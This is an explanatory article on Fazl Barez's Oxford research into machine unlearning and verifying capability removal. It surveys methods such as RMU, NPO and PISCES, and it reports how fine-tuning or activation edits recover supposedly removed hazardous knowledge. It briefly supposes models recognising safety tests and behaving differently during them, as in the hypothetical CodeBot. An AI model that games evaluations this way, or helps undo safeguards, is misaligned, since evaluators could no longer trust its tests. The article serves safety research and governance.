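# Fazl Barez and technical AI safety research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

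## Who Fazl Barez is and what the Oxford group studies

Suppose an AI developer tells a government that its newest model can no longer help anyone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The developer says the model learned some dangerous biology and computer security from its training text, but engineers have since removed that knowledge from the model. Officials must decide whether to believe this, and their decision could affect, for example, whether the company may sell access to the model or let the public download it.

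The obvious check is to ask the model dangerous questions. If it writes a working attack, the officials know it can. If it fails a thousand questions, they know only how it responded to those questions. It might do better with different wording, or it might have behaved well because something in the questions marked them as a test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

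Fazl Barez, the first author of that survey, leads technical safety research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a University of Oxford programme on how societies should govern advanced AI. His work addresses two questions relevant to the officials' problem. The first is whether engineers can remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model at all. The second is whether anyone can look inside the model and confirm what knowledge it contains or why it behaves as it does.

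### The Initiative and the lab

AIGI belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which runs research programmes on global problems. Its directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of the most advanced AI models, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), AIGI helps decision-makers develop regulation and international standards, and its affiliates hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute. AIGI also trains graduates for careers in government, industry and civil society.

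Barez's part of this work is called technical AI governance, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The field exists because policymakers can ask for things that nobody yet knows how to do. For example, a law might require developers to remove a model's dangerous capabilities before release. That law would be only as effective as the available methods for removing those capabilities and checking the result, so somebody has to find out how good those methods are.

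AIGI launched a programme in the field with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science in March 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) announced plans to support four to eight doctoral students a year and introduced Barez as the new leader of AIGI's work on AI safety and interpretability. Most of the students come from engineering and computer science, and the programme aims to teach them enough law and policy to be useful to a regulator. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among its main concerns, funded the programme, recommending £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025).

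Barez is a Senior Researcher at Oxford and leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab. The Oxford Martin School also calls him Technical Director of AIGI in its recent news. According to the School's *Dr Fazl Barez*, he was previously a research consultant at the AI company Anthropic, a technology and security policy fellow at the American policy research institute RAND Corporation, and co-director of the AI safety research organisation Apart Research. He also teaches Oxford's courses on AI safety and alignment and on interpretability.

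The TSG Lab is a small group in the engineering department. It lists two principal investigators (Barez and Trager), two research fellows, four graduate students, three research assistants and a visitor. It is unusual for a scholar of international relations to co-lead an engineering group, and the projects show the influence of both leaders. The University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* describes one project on removing dangerous capabilities from neural networks without degrading their general performance. Another turns research on the internal workings of models into frameworks for auditing and regulatory oversight. Others concern deception in advanced models, automated checking of a model's reasoning, and how increasingly capable AI affects human decision-making and institutional power.

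Barez has also argued for this combination in public. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better instruments for measuring the safety of advanced AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, they argue that present instruments are not good enough to establish whether AI is slipping out of human control, and that improving them is a realistic way to rein in both the technology and the companies that own it. This hopeful claim assumes that research will solve the measurement problem, but the lab's own results on this are mixed.

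### What is inside a language model

To follow those results, readers need to know roughly what a model is made of. One example will illustrate all the parts. A user asks a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, why it is risky for a program to copy a visitor's password into memory without checking its length.

The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the password. A longer password overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra text carefully can change what the program does next. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and computer security courses routinely teach it.

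Software first cuts the question into short pieces of text, called tokens, and replaces each with a long list of numbers. The model then works on these lists in stages, called **layers**. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer does two things to them. An attention step carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the list for "length" comes to reflect the word "password" before it. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately, and a good part of the model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Both steps add their results to what was there before. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

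after attention = input + Attention(input)

output = after attention + MLP(after attention)

and hands the output to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. If all has gone well, "overflow" scores highly at the right moment. The model adds a token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The model uses two kinds of numbers to do this. The **weights** are what the model multiplies its inputs by. Training sets them by adjusting them a little at a time as the model predicts text, and they then stay the same whatever the user types. The **activations** are the intermediate results, and they are different for every question. Whatever the model has retained about buffer overflows must be in the weights, since nothing else carries over from training. The weights are a very long list of unlabelled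 numbers, so nobody can look up "buffer overflow" in them, but a researcher can run the question through the model and watch the activations.

A **neuron** is one of the small units inside the MLP step. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the original transformer, this function replaces negative sums with zero. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 3 and −0.25 and a constant of zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5, so the neuron's activation is 1. If the inputs are 0 and 2, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is zero. Real neurons have far more inputs, and a model has a great many neurons.

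If a neuron's activation is high whenever a text deals with memory errors and close to zero otherwise, the neuron may represent that concept. The evidence is stronger if forcing the activation up or down also shifts the model's answers towards or away from memory errors. Barez and colleagues require both kinds of evidence before saying that a neuron corresponds to a concept. Often, though, one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. This makes it hard to delete dangerous knowledge neuron by neuron, since the same neuron may also serve harmless functions.

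**Fine-tuning** is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A developer who doesn't want the model to discuss security flaws could fine-tune it on a few thousand conversations in which the assistant declines to do so. This changes the model's weights and behaviour, but it may not remove the facts about memory. The model may only have become less likely to produce them when asked directly, and further fine-tuning on different examples could make it produce them again.

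Who can do that second round depends on how the developer releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so that they can watch for misuse and block it. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an **open-weight model**, including by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This is a much harder case for officials weighing a claim of removal, because the removal has to withstand deliberate attempts to reverse it.

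### Knowledge and capability

The developer in the opening case said the model "can no longer help" with an attack. This claim is about a **capability**, something a model can do, and is much larger than a claim about a piece of **knowledge**.

Breaking into a company's server through a buffer overflow is a capability that requires skill and many pieces of knowledge, one of which is that an overlong password overwrites neighbouring memory. A model has to read unfamiliar code, spot the missing length check, work out how the program arranges its memory, write the input that exploits it, and revise the attempt when it fails. Nearly all of that is ordinary programming. An engineer might remove every trace of the term "buffer overflow" from the model and still leave it able to read the code, notice that nothing limits the password's length, and work out the same attack.

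This difficulty is central to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey by nineteen authors, including Trager. They warn that a model may rebuild a capability in chemistry or cybersecurity by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. They think removal is most promising for privacy, where a company asked to delete somebody's home address from a model has a definite item to look for. No comparable list of items makes up the ability to carry out a cyberattack, and a list long enough to be safe would include much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

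Much of the relevant information is also **dual-use knowledge**, which has both good and harmful uses. The engineer who repairs the password program needs to understand the overflow as well as the attacker does. In biology and chemistry, medical researchers may rely on facts that could also help someone make a weapon. So even with a perfect removal tool, somebody would still have to decide what to remove, and the technical literature alone cannot settle that.

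### Unlearning and interpretability

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge or behaviour. Its other abilities should stay intact.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers also change parts of the model, for instance by switching off a group of neurons, to test whether those parts cause the behaviour.

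The developer would rely on unlearning to make its claim true, and the officials would want interpretability to check it. A model that has undergone unlearning might answer the password question by saying that it does not know. The information may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there with only the model's usual route to it blocked. It is also possible that the fact is gone but the model can, with a little prompting, work it out from what it has learned about memory. The officials would see the same reply in all three cases, but only the first would justify much confidence, and they could hope to tell the cases apart only by examining the model's internals.

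This kind of examination may not be good enough yet. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can correctly identify one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. A regulator who finds one store of dangerous knowledge in a model therefore cannot conclude that it is the only one. The examination also requires access to the model's activations, which a developer who sells the model as a service need not provide. In its account of the survey by Barez and colleagues, the University of Oxford reports their view that understanding how models work does not, on its own, solve the problems of AI safety.

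Barez and his collaborators came to these questions through work on individual neurons. The TSG Lab's publication list for 2023 includes *Neuron to Graph* and *DeepDecipher*, two early tools for identifying what neurons in language models respond to. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, from 2024, studies models that regain a concept after researchers remove the neurons that carried it. The unlearning survey appeared in January 2025, shortly before Barez joined AIGI. Papers on explanation followed later that year, including *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and *Query Circuits*, on tracing how a model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt. In 2026 Barez set out an agenda for auditing models with automated interpretability tools, and the large interpretability survey followed in November.

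## How machine unlearning works and why removed knowledge comes back

The January 2025 unlearning survey combines a literature review with an argument and contains no new experiments. Barez conceived the survey and wrote most of it. Tingchen Fu and Ameya Prabhu contributed heavily to the parts on applications and methods, and the other authors whose roles it lists gave feedback and advice.

Barez and colleagues define unlearning in terms of a **forget set**, a collection of examples that specifies what the model should neither show nor retain. Many methods also use a **retain set**, which contains examples of what the model should keep. In the buffer overflow example, the forget set might contain security papers on memory errors, and the retain set might contain ordinary programming manuals.

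Most unlearning methods seem to stop a model from showing the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

The survey lists five dimensions for judging a method:

- Generalisability: the model also fails when the same question comes in a different form.
- Locality: its harmless abilities are unaffected.
- Efficiency: the method needs only limited time and computing power.
- Robustness to adversarial attack: an attacker cannot work out whether a given text was in the training data, or reconstruct that text from the model.
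- Robustness to relearning: further training does not easily bring the knowledge back.

Relearning is where current methods do worst, and the reasons lie in how they work.

### Four methods

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "overflow" a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would raise the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. To unlearn, engineers follow the gradient instead:

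new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the forget-set loss

The model gets worse at predicting hazardous text. It also tends to get worse at everything else, because the same weights serve other purposes. And since −log p has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. A common remedy is to train on both sets at once and minimise

retain-set loss − forget-set loss

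Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar to gradient ascent, but it makes smaller updates once the model has moved away from the unwanted answers.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) targets the activations. Engineers choose a layer and a fixed list of random numbers. They then fine-tune the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to the random list, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. The quantity to minimise is

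(distance from forget-text activations to the random list)² + α × (distance from retain-text activations to their original values)²

where α sets how much preserving the old behaviour counts. Later layers then receive noise whenever the hazardous subject comes up, and the answers are little better than guesses.

RMU takes little compute and does little damage to general performance. But *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early version that changed the weights of only three layers and left most of the network unchanged. Barez and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that appears once the model detects a hazardous context. If that is right, RMU interferes with the model's use of hazardous knowledge, which may still be in the weights.

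**Task vectors** start by making the problem worse. Engineers train a copy of the model on the forget set, measure how far each weight moved, and subtract that movement from the original:

new weights = original weights − λ × (copy's weights − original weights)

Suppose a model has just three weights: 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80. Training a copy on the forget set changes them to 0.70, −0.20 and 0.70, so the task vector is 0.20, 0 and −0.10. Subtracting all of it (λ = 1) from the original weights gives 0.30, −0.20 and 0.90, while subtracting half gives 0.40, −0.20 and 0.85. This calculation doesn't show which λ is right, and according to the survey, the method's main weakness is its sensitivity to such settings. The first weight might also help the model read ordinary code, so changing it could impair that ability.

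**Editing located parameters** is the most surgical approach. Each neuron in an MLP step has a fixed list of output weights, v, and the step adds up these lists, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, a:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

If engineers know which neurons carry a concept, they can set those neurons to zero and leave the others alone. But the right neurons are hard to find, especially when one neuron carries several concepts.

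### The pruning experiment

Barez had tested neuron removal a year before the survey. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez fine-tuned three small language models that were already old (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

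They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms. DistilBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

The concept had also moved, which monitoring only the deleted neurons would not have shown. In the original DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining, the largest share was two layers earlier. In GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. The neurons that came to represent it had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT initially responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. Two passes later it responded to "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and by the end it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as to its two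 original words.

The evidence is weaker for DistilGPT2. Removing the top-ranked neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random halved it, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most. The retraining text was also full of labelled place names, which limits the findings more generally. Lo and colleagues showed that the ability returns quickly, but the models may have learned some of it afresh. To show that the knowledge had been there all along, researchers would have to restore it with text that does not contain it.

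### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this with an RMU model in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which experts wrote to cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

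The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4%, and after RMU it scored 29.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%. Its general knowledge barely changed. Ten such examples cannot teach a model virology, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have stayed in the weights after RMU. In a separate test, the researchers restored the full score by altering activations while the model ran, without changing any weights.

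A model given ordinary safety training, which taught it only to refuse hazardous questions, recovered to 57.0% after the same ten-example fine-tuning, less than the RMU model did. The NPO model recovered somewhat less, to 52.7%. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Part of the recovery could be a return of test-taking tricks that RMU had also disrupted. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that simply picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test. Such tricks can hardly account for all of the recovery, since 61.6% is well above 46%.

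Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised another way to distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the facts left out of retraining also return, the model must have kept them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods under this test.

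### Why matching the right answers is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better unlearning method than these would leave nothing behind. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English only. The second model had never learned Korean, so they used it as the ideal target for removing Korean from the first.

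They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically on both Korean and English text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. The same thing happened when the skill being removed was multiplication and division.

A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. So the outputs were not passing on any hidden Korean, and the difference came from the starting weights. Once the outputs are right, nothing in fine-tuning pushes a model to remove its old internal mechanisms, and most of those in the bilingual model evidently survived. This is a problem for all methods that fine-tune a model's outputs, since even a perfect match to the ideal answers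 did not remove the knowledge durably.

### Attempts at more durable removal

The random network suggests a remedy. Engineers can apply ordinary unlearning first and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process called **distillation**. The new network learns what the old one does and does not inherit what it merely hides. But this is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network instead of discarding it:

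damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the network to imitate the unlearned model. More damage made the removal more durable but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting network resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the compute.

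Those figures come from the language and arithmetic tasks, where the relearning tests ran for up to 500 training steps (a step is one small update of the weights). On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter model, the method still slowed relearning. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two effects. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair training there, which is plausible but has not been shown.

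Barez's own contribution to durable removal is a parameter-editing method called PISCES, introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), on which he is one of five authors. PISCES tries to get around the problem of neurons that serve several concepts by editing something finer than a neuron.

PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features in the hope that each has one meaning. Because an MLP step's output is a sum of the v lists, the autoencoder can split those lists too. The researchers look for features that push the model towards words connected with a concept, such as Harry Potter, and check the selection by hand. They then find the v lists where those features are strong, set the features to negative values, rebuild the lists and put them back in the model.

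They tested the method on eleven concepts in two models, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). To measure specificity, they asked the models about related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To measure robustness, they retrained the models on text about the erased concept that excluded the answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, with Gemma first and Llama second. ELM is another fine-tuning method, and MEMIT edits individual facts.

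| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 51.5 / 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 52.1 / 100.8 |

PISCES is only slightly better than its rivals at stopping a model from giving the answers, but its unlearning survives retraining better, particularly on Llama, where retraining undid nearly all of the other methods' unlearning. On Gemma, MEMIT almost ties with PISCES after retraining, but it damaged the model so much that the model kept only 57% of its MMLU score.

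Still, half to two-thirds of the original accuracy came back, so an official could not treat the concept as gone. PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has captured as a feature, and it did poorly on uranium, for which the autoencoder lacked clear features. It also leaves the attention steps unchanged, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that these may store knowledge too.

The most durable results come from leaving the material out of the training data, which isn't unlearning and doesn't help with a model that already exists. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without the hazardous biology. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then reviewed some of those. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version removed about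 8% of the main training documents, with no visible loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that earlier researchers added after training generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if there was none to uncover.

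Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a model with a search tool might find what it never learned. A second safeguard, which scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, stopped models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, and point out that the WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also fairly weak for their size, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for much more capable ones.

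### Results from 2026

Two papers from early 2026 found that unlearning did not reliably keep knowledge out of models that had already learned it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all performance on the WMDP biology questions returned after 200 steps of fine-tuning. Its method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on unrelated Wikipedia text, but it failed when the training text was related biology papers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the tester tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). Some appeared durable only when the steps were small.

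Two papers from November 2026 are more encouraging. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a form of protection to NPO and tests it on the WMDP biology questions. After relearning on 60 hazardous examples, the model with plain NPO scored 63%, while the protected model scored 36%, which is still above guessing. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the rule for updating weights during unlearning so that it treats each block of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. With this rule, an NPO model stayed close to one that had never seen the forget set, even after retraining on a tenth of that set.

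These experiments use different models, data and measures, so their figures can't be ranked directly, but the gap is very wide. Filtering has withstood 10,000 steps of training on hundreds of millions of tokens, while the protected NPO model's unlearning had already weakened after 60 examples. The learning-rate result is also a reason to discount claims of durability based on only a few training settings.

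A developer who keeps the weights private can also repeat the removal after fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests storing the change that K-FADE makes to the weights and reapplying it, with little compute, whenever a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service. The removal then doesn't have to survive fine-tuning, but the developer needs access to the model afterwards. The developer doesn't have that access when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own computer.

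## What a claim that a dangerous capability was removed can show

The central argument of the 2025 unlearning survey is that solving the problem of relearning would not let a developer promise that a model is unable to help with a cyberattack. Even if the developer could permanently delete any fact it chose from the model, it would not know which facts to delete.

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning gets harder as a behaviour becomes harder to trace to its source in the training data. Personal details, the most promising target, come from a few identifiable records, while general knowledge of a subject comes from many documents. Some knowledge is harmful only when certain people have it, so finding its source is not enough to decide whether to remove it. Capabilities are the hardest case, because they can arise from a combination of basic skills that is not found in any particular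 document.

### The password program again

Suppose engineers want to remove a model's ability to exploit buffer overflows. They fill the forget set with published attacks, security lectures and papers on memory errors. The unlearning works perfectly, and the model retains neither the term nor any of the known attacks.

A user then shows the model the password program and asks why it crashes when the password is long. The model retains information on how the language copies text, how programs arrange their memory and how to read a crash report, because ordinary programmers need all of this. It may infer that the extra characters overwrote something important. A few more questions about what is stored next in memory could take the user much of the way to an attack, without anything from the forget set.

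The engineers could add memory layout and crash reports to the forget set, but then the model would be much less useful to the programmer fixing the program, who may want to trigger the overflow again to test the repair. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that managing dual-use knowledge requires access controls that depend on the context.

Removing a capability can also make a model less safe. A model that has lost the concept of an overflow might leave out the length check when it writes code, or miss the same omission in someone else's code. Barez and colleagues call these gaps blind spots. The model could also become worse at refusing, because it has to recognise an attack before it can decline to help with one.

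### How well supported the argument is

The password example is a thought experiment, and much of the survey's case also rests on thought experiments. The basic distinction between deleting data and controlling what a model can do has more concrete support. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction and gives an example from image generation.

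The example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures whose licences permit reuse. Those pictures include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet Cooper and colleagues show that the model can produce a recognisable Mickey. It presumably learned his appearance from people's photographs of places like Disney World. This is a weaker case than a model building a capability entirely from harmless parts, because Mickey was in the photographs, but it shows how easily a list of things to delete can miss something.

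Some of the survey's most alarming statements lack experimental support. Barez and colleagues write that a model may develop new, harder-to-detect synthesis routes after unlearning knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They take this to suggest that knowledge is more entangled than researchers had understood, but cite no model that has done this. They also suggest, again without an example, that repeated unlearning and retraining may make a model harder to change later. They cite Barez's pruning experiment for the claim that models may compensate for removal in ways that create new safety risks. The small models in it regained the ability to pick out names, which is a kind of compensation but poses little safety risk.

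The survey also describes the limits on capability control as "inherent", which it argues but does not prove. A proof would have to show that any model with enough harmless knowledge to be useful can rebuild the harmful capability. Whether models can do this probably depends on the field. Exploiting an overflow mostly requires reasoning about code that the model can see, whereas biological weapons work may depend more on experimental results that a model could not easily deduce.

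The data-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because their models did not acquire the missing biology from further training on unrelated text. However, multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can carry out a project. More capable models, which worry regulators most, might also infer much more from the same harmless material.

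### A ladder of claims

A developer that says it removed a dangerous capability could mean several things, and officials need to know which. The survey by Barez and colleagues sets demanding criteria for verifying removal. The removed knowledge should stay inaccessible in long interactions, in new contexts and under deliberate attack, and the model should not be able to rebuild the capability indirectly. The table ranks such criteria from the weakest claim to the strongest, and the ranking is this reference's own.

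| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a test | Scores close to guessing on the hazardous subject, with other abilities intact | Different wording might bring out the answers |
| It fails under determined questioning | Long attempts by skilled testers, including automated attacks and unusual phrasing | The knowledge may still be in the weights |
| It still fails after fine-tuning | Retraining on unrelated, related and hazardous text, with many training settings | Someone with more data or a better method might succeed |
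| No trace of the knowledge is found inside | A search of weights and activations by people with full access | The search may miss a second store of the knowledge |
| It cannot rebuild the skill | Realistic tasks, with the tools and harmless reference material that a user would have | A new tool or a cleverer user might supply what was missing |

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested did badly on the biology questions until they fine-tuned it. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning but could still use a hazardous passage a researcher gave them.

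Stronger evidence for one claim does not always strengthen the case for another. A model might retain none of the deleted material and still work out the overflow attack by reasoning, while another might store many hazardous facts but lack the programming skill to use them.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on how it releases the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, offers no fine-tuning and watches for misuse, showing that the model resists determined questioning may be enough for some purposes. A developer that publishes the weights needs the fine-tuning evidence as well. How far officials can rely on a search of the model's internals depends on how good the interpretability tools are.

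Testing the claim about rebuilding requires giving the model a task rather than a list of questions. For the password program, testers could give the unlearned model the code, ordinary programming manuals and software for inspecting memory, and ask it to produce a working attack. They could run the same task on the original model to check that it is possible. If the unlearned model succeeds, the developer's claim is false. If it fails, the result applies only to that program, those tools and that amount of effort, and testers would need many such tasks before they could say much about cyberattacks in general.

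### Deletion in law

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to privacy law, but the fit is awkward even there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data. According to the survey, legal frameworks assume that data is either deleted or not, while existing checks on a model can give only probabilities.

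A simple calculation shows what this means in practice. Suppose a model fails all 1,000 questions in a test. If its true chance of answering each question were 0.3%, it would still fail all of them about one time in twenty:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.3% has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the attacker asks the same kinds of question as the testers, but a determined attacker would look for kinds the testers had missed.

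The contrast between strict law and uncertain tests is slightly overstated, though. Cooper and colleagues discuss a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice let Google meet removal requests by hiding links in its search results for EU countries, without necessarily deleting the stored information. The measures had to prevent users there from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Cooper and colleagues expect authorities to judge attempts to stop a model revealing personal data in a similar way, by asking whether the effort was reasonable and how hard it is for testers to extract the data. That standard is workable for many privacy complaints but less reassuring for weapons, where a single successful extraction could do enormous harm.

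The remedy also has to match the complaint. Cooper and colleagues distinguish removal, which usually means taking data out of the training set and training a new model, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. They count most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression. If a company used someone's data without consent, suppression may not address the complaint at all. Retraining without a person's records may not stop a model from revealing that person's illness, because the model could infer it from similar people's records and a few details in the user's question.

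*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held on 17 July 2025 for data protection regulators from around the world and academic researchers, including Cooper. One expert there made much the same point about probabilities as the survey: tests of a system's behaviour can show how likely it is to behave as intended, but cannot establish whether it will.

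The researchers also agreed that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or editing their weights to make them unlearn material. Most were using filters to keep unwanted material from users. So an official who hears that a developer has "removed" something should first ask whether the model itself has changed. At least one expert at the meeting objected to relying on filters, because users can get around them, and argued that regulators should care about what a model stores as well as what it normally produces.

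Gray and Smith also report advice on choosing a test that fits the aim. Testers should look for word-for-word copying if the aim is to stop a model reproducing a book, but if the aim is to protect facts about a person, they should look for those facts in any wording. The same model could pass the first test and fail the second.

### Why a certificate can lapse

Even a thorough test describes only the model as it was when it was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 blog post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, which Barez's TSG Lab lists among its publications, considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users after release.

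At present, developers generally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks up stored text, and its weights stay the same. Under continual learning, the weights would change as people used the model, so users would soon have a different model from the one evaluators tested.

The post illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from conversations for six months. Its behaviour can change without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and it gradually refuses less. It might even learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them.

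If a developer has used unlearning, the first of these changes would amount to relearning through ordinary use. Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that the conversations might not need to be about security.

CodeBot is hypothetical, and the post contains no experiments. According to the post, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and might still be some way off. But developers already update their models from time to time, which raises a similar problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* offers a proof, supported by experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses, the most common kind, cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update. "Aligned" here covers properties such as safety, honesty and protection of private data. Evaluators cannot overcome this limit just by asking more questions.

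A member of the public who reads that a model passed a test cannot be sure which version was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 gave enough information to link a published safety evaluation to the system that people were using. A government could demand this information privately.

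*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) already recommended continuing to review models after release, partly because a developer might fine-tune them or give them new tools.

The Oxford post suggests that developers could log what a model learns, or keep the parts that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. It also suggests that regulators could monitor models continuously and set "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from its tested state.

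Drift bounds would be hard to set for removed knowledge. The ten examples that restored most of the RMU model's score probably changed its weights very little, so a limit on the overall change in weights might never trigger a new test. The post points out that a model that learns from every interaction also learns from its evaluations, so with repeated testing it may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

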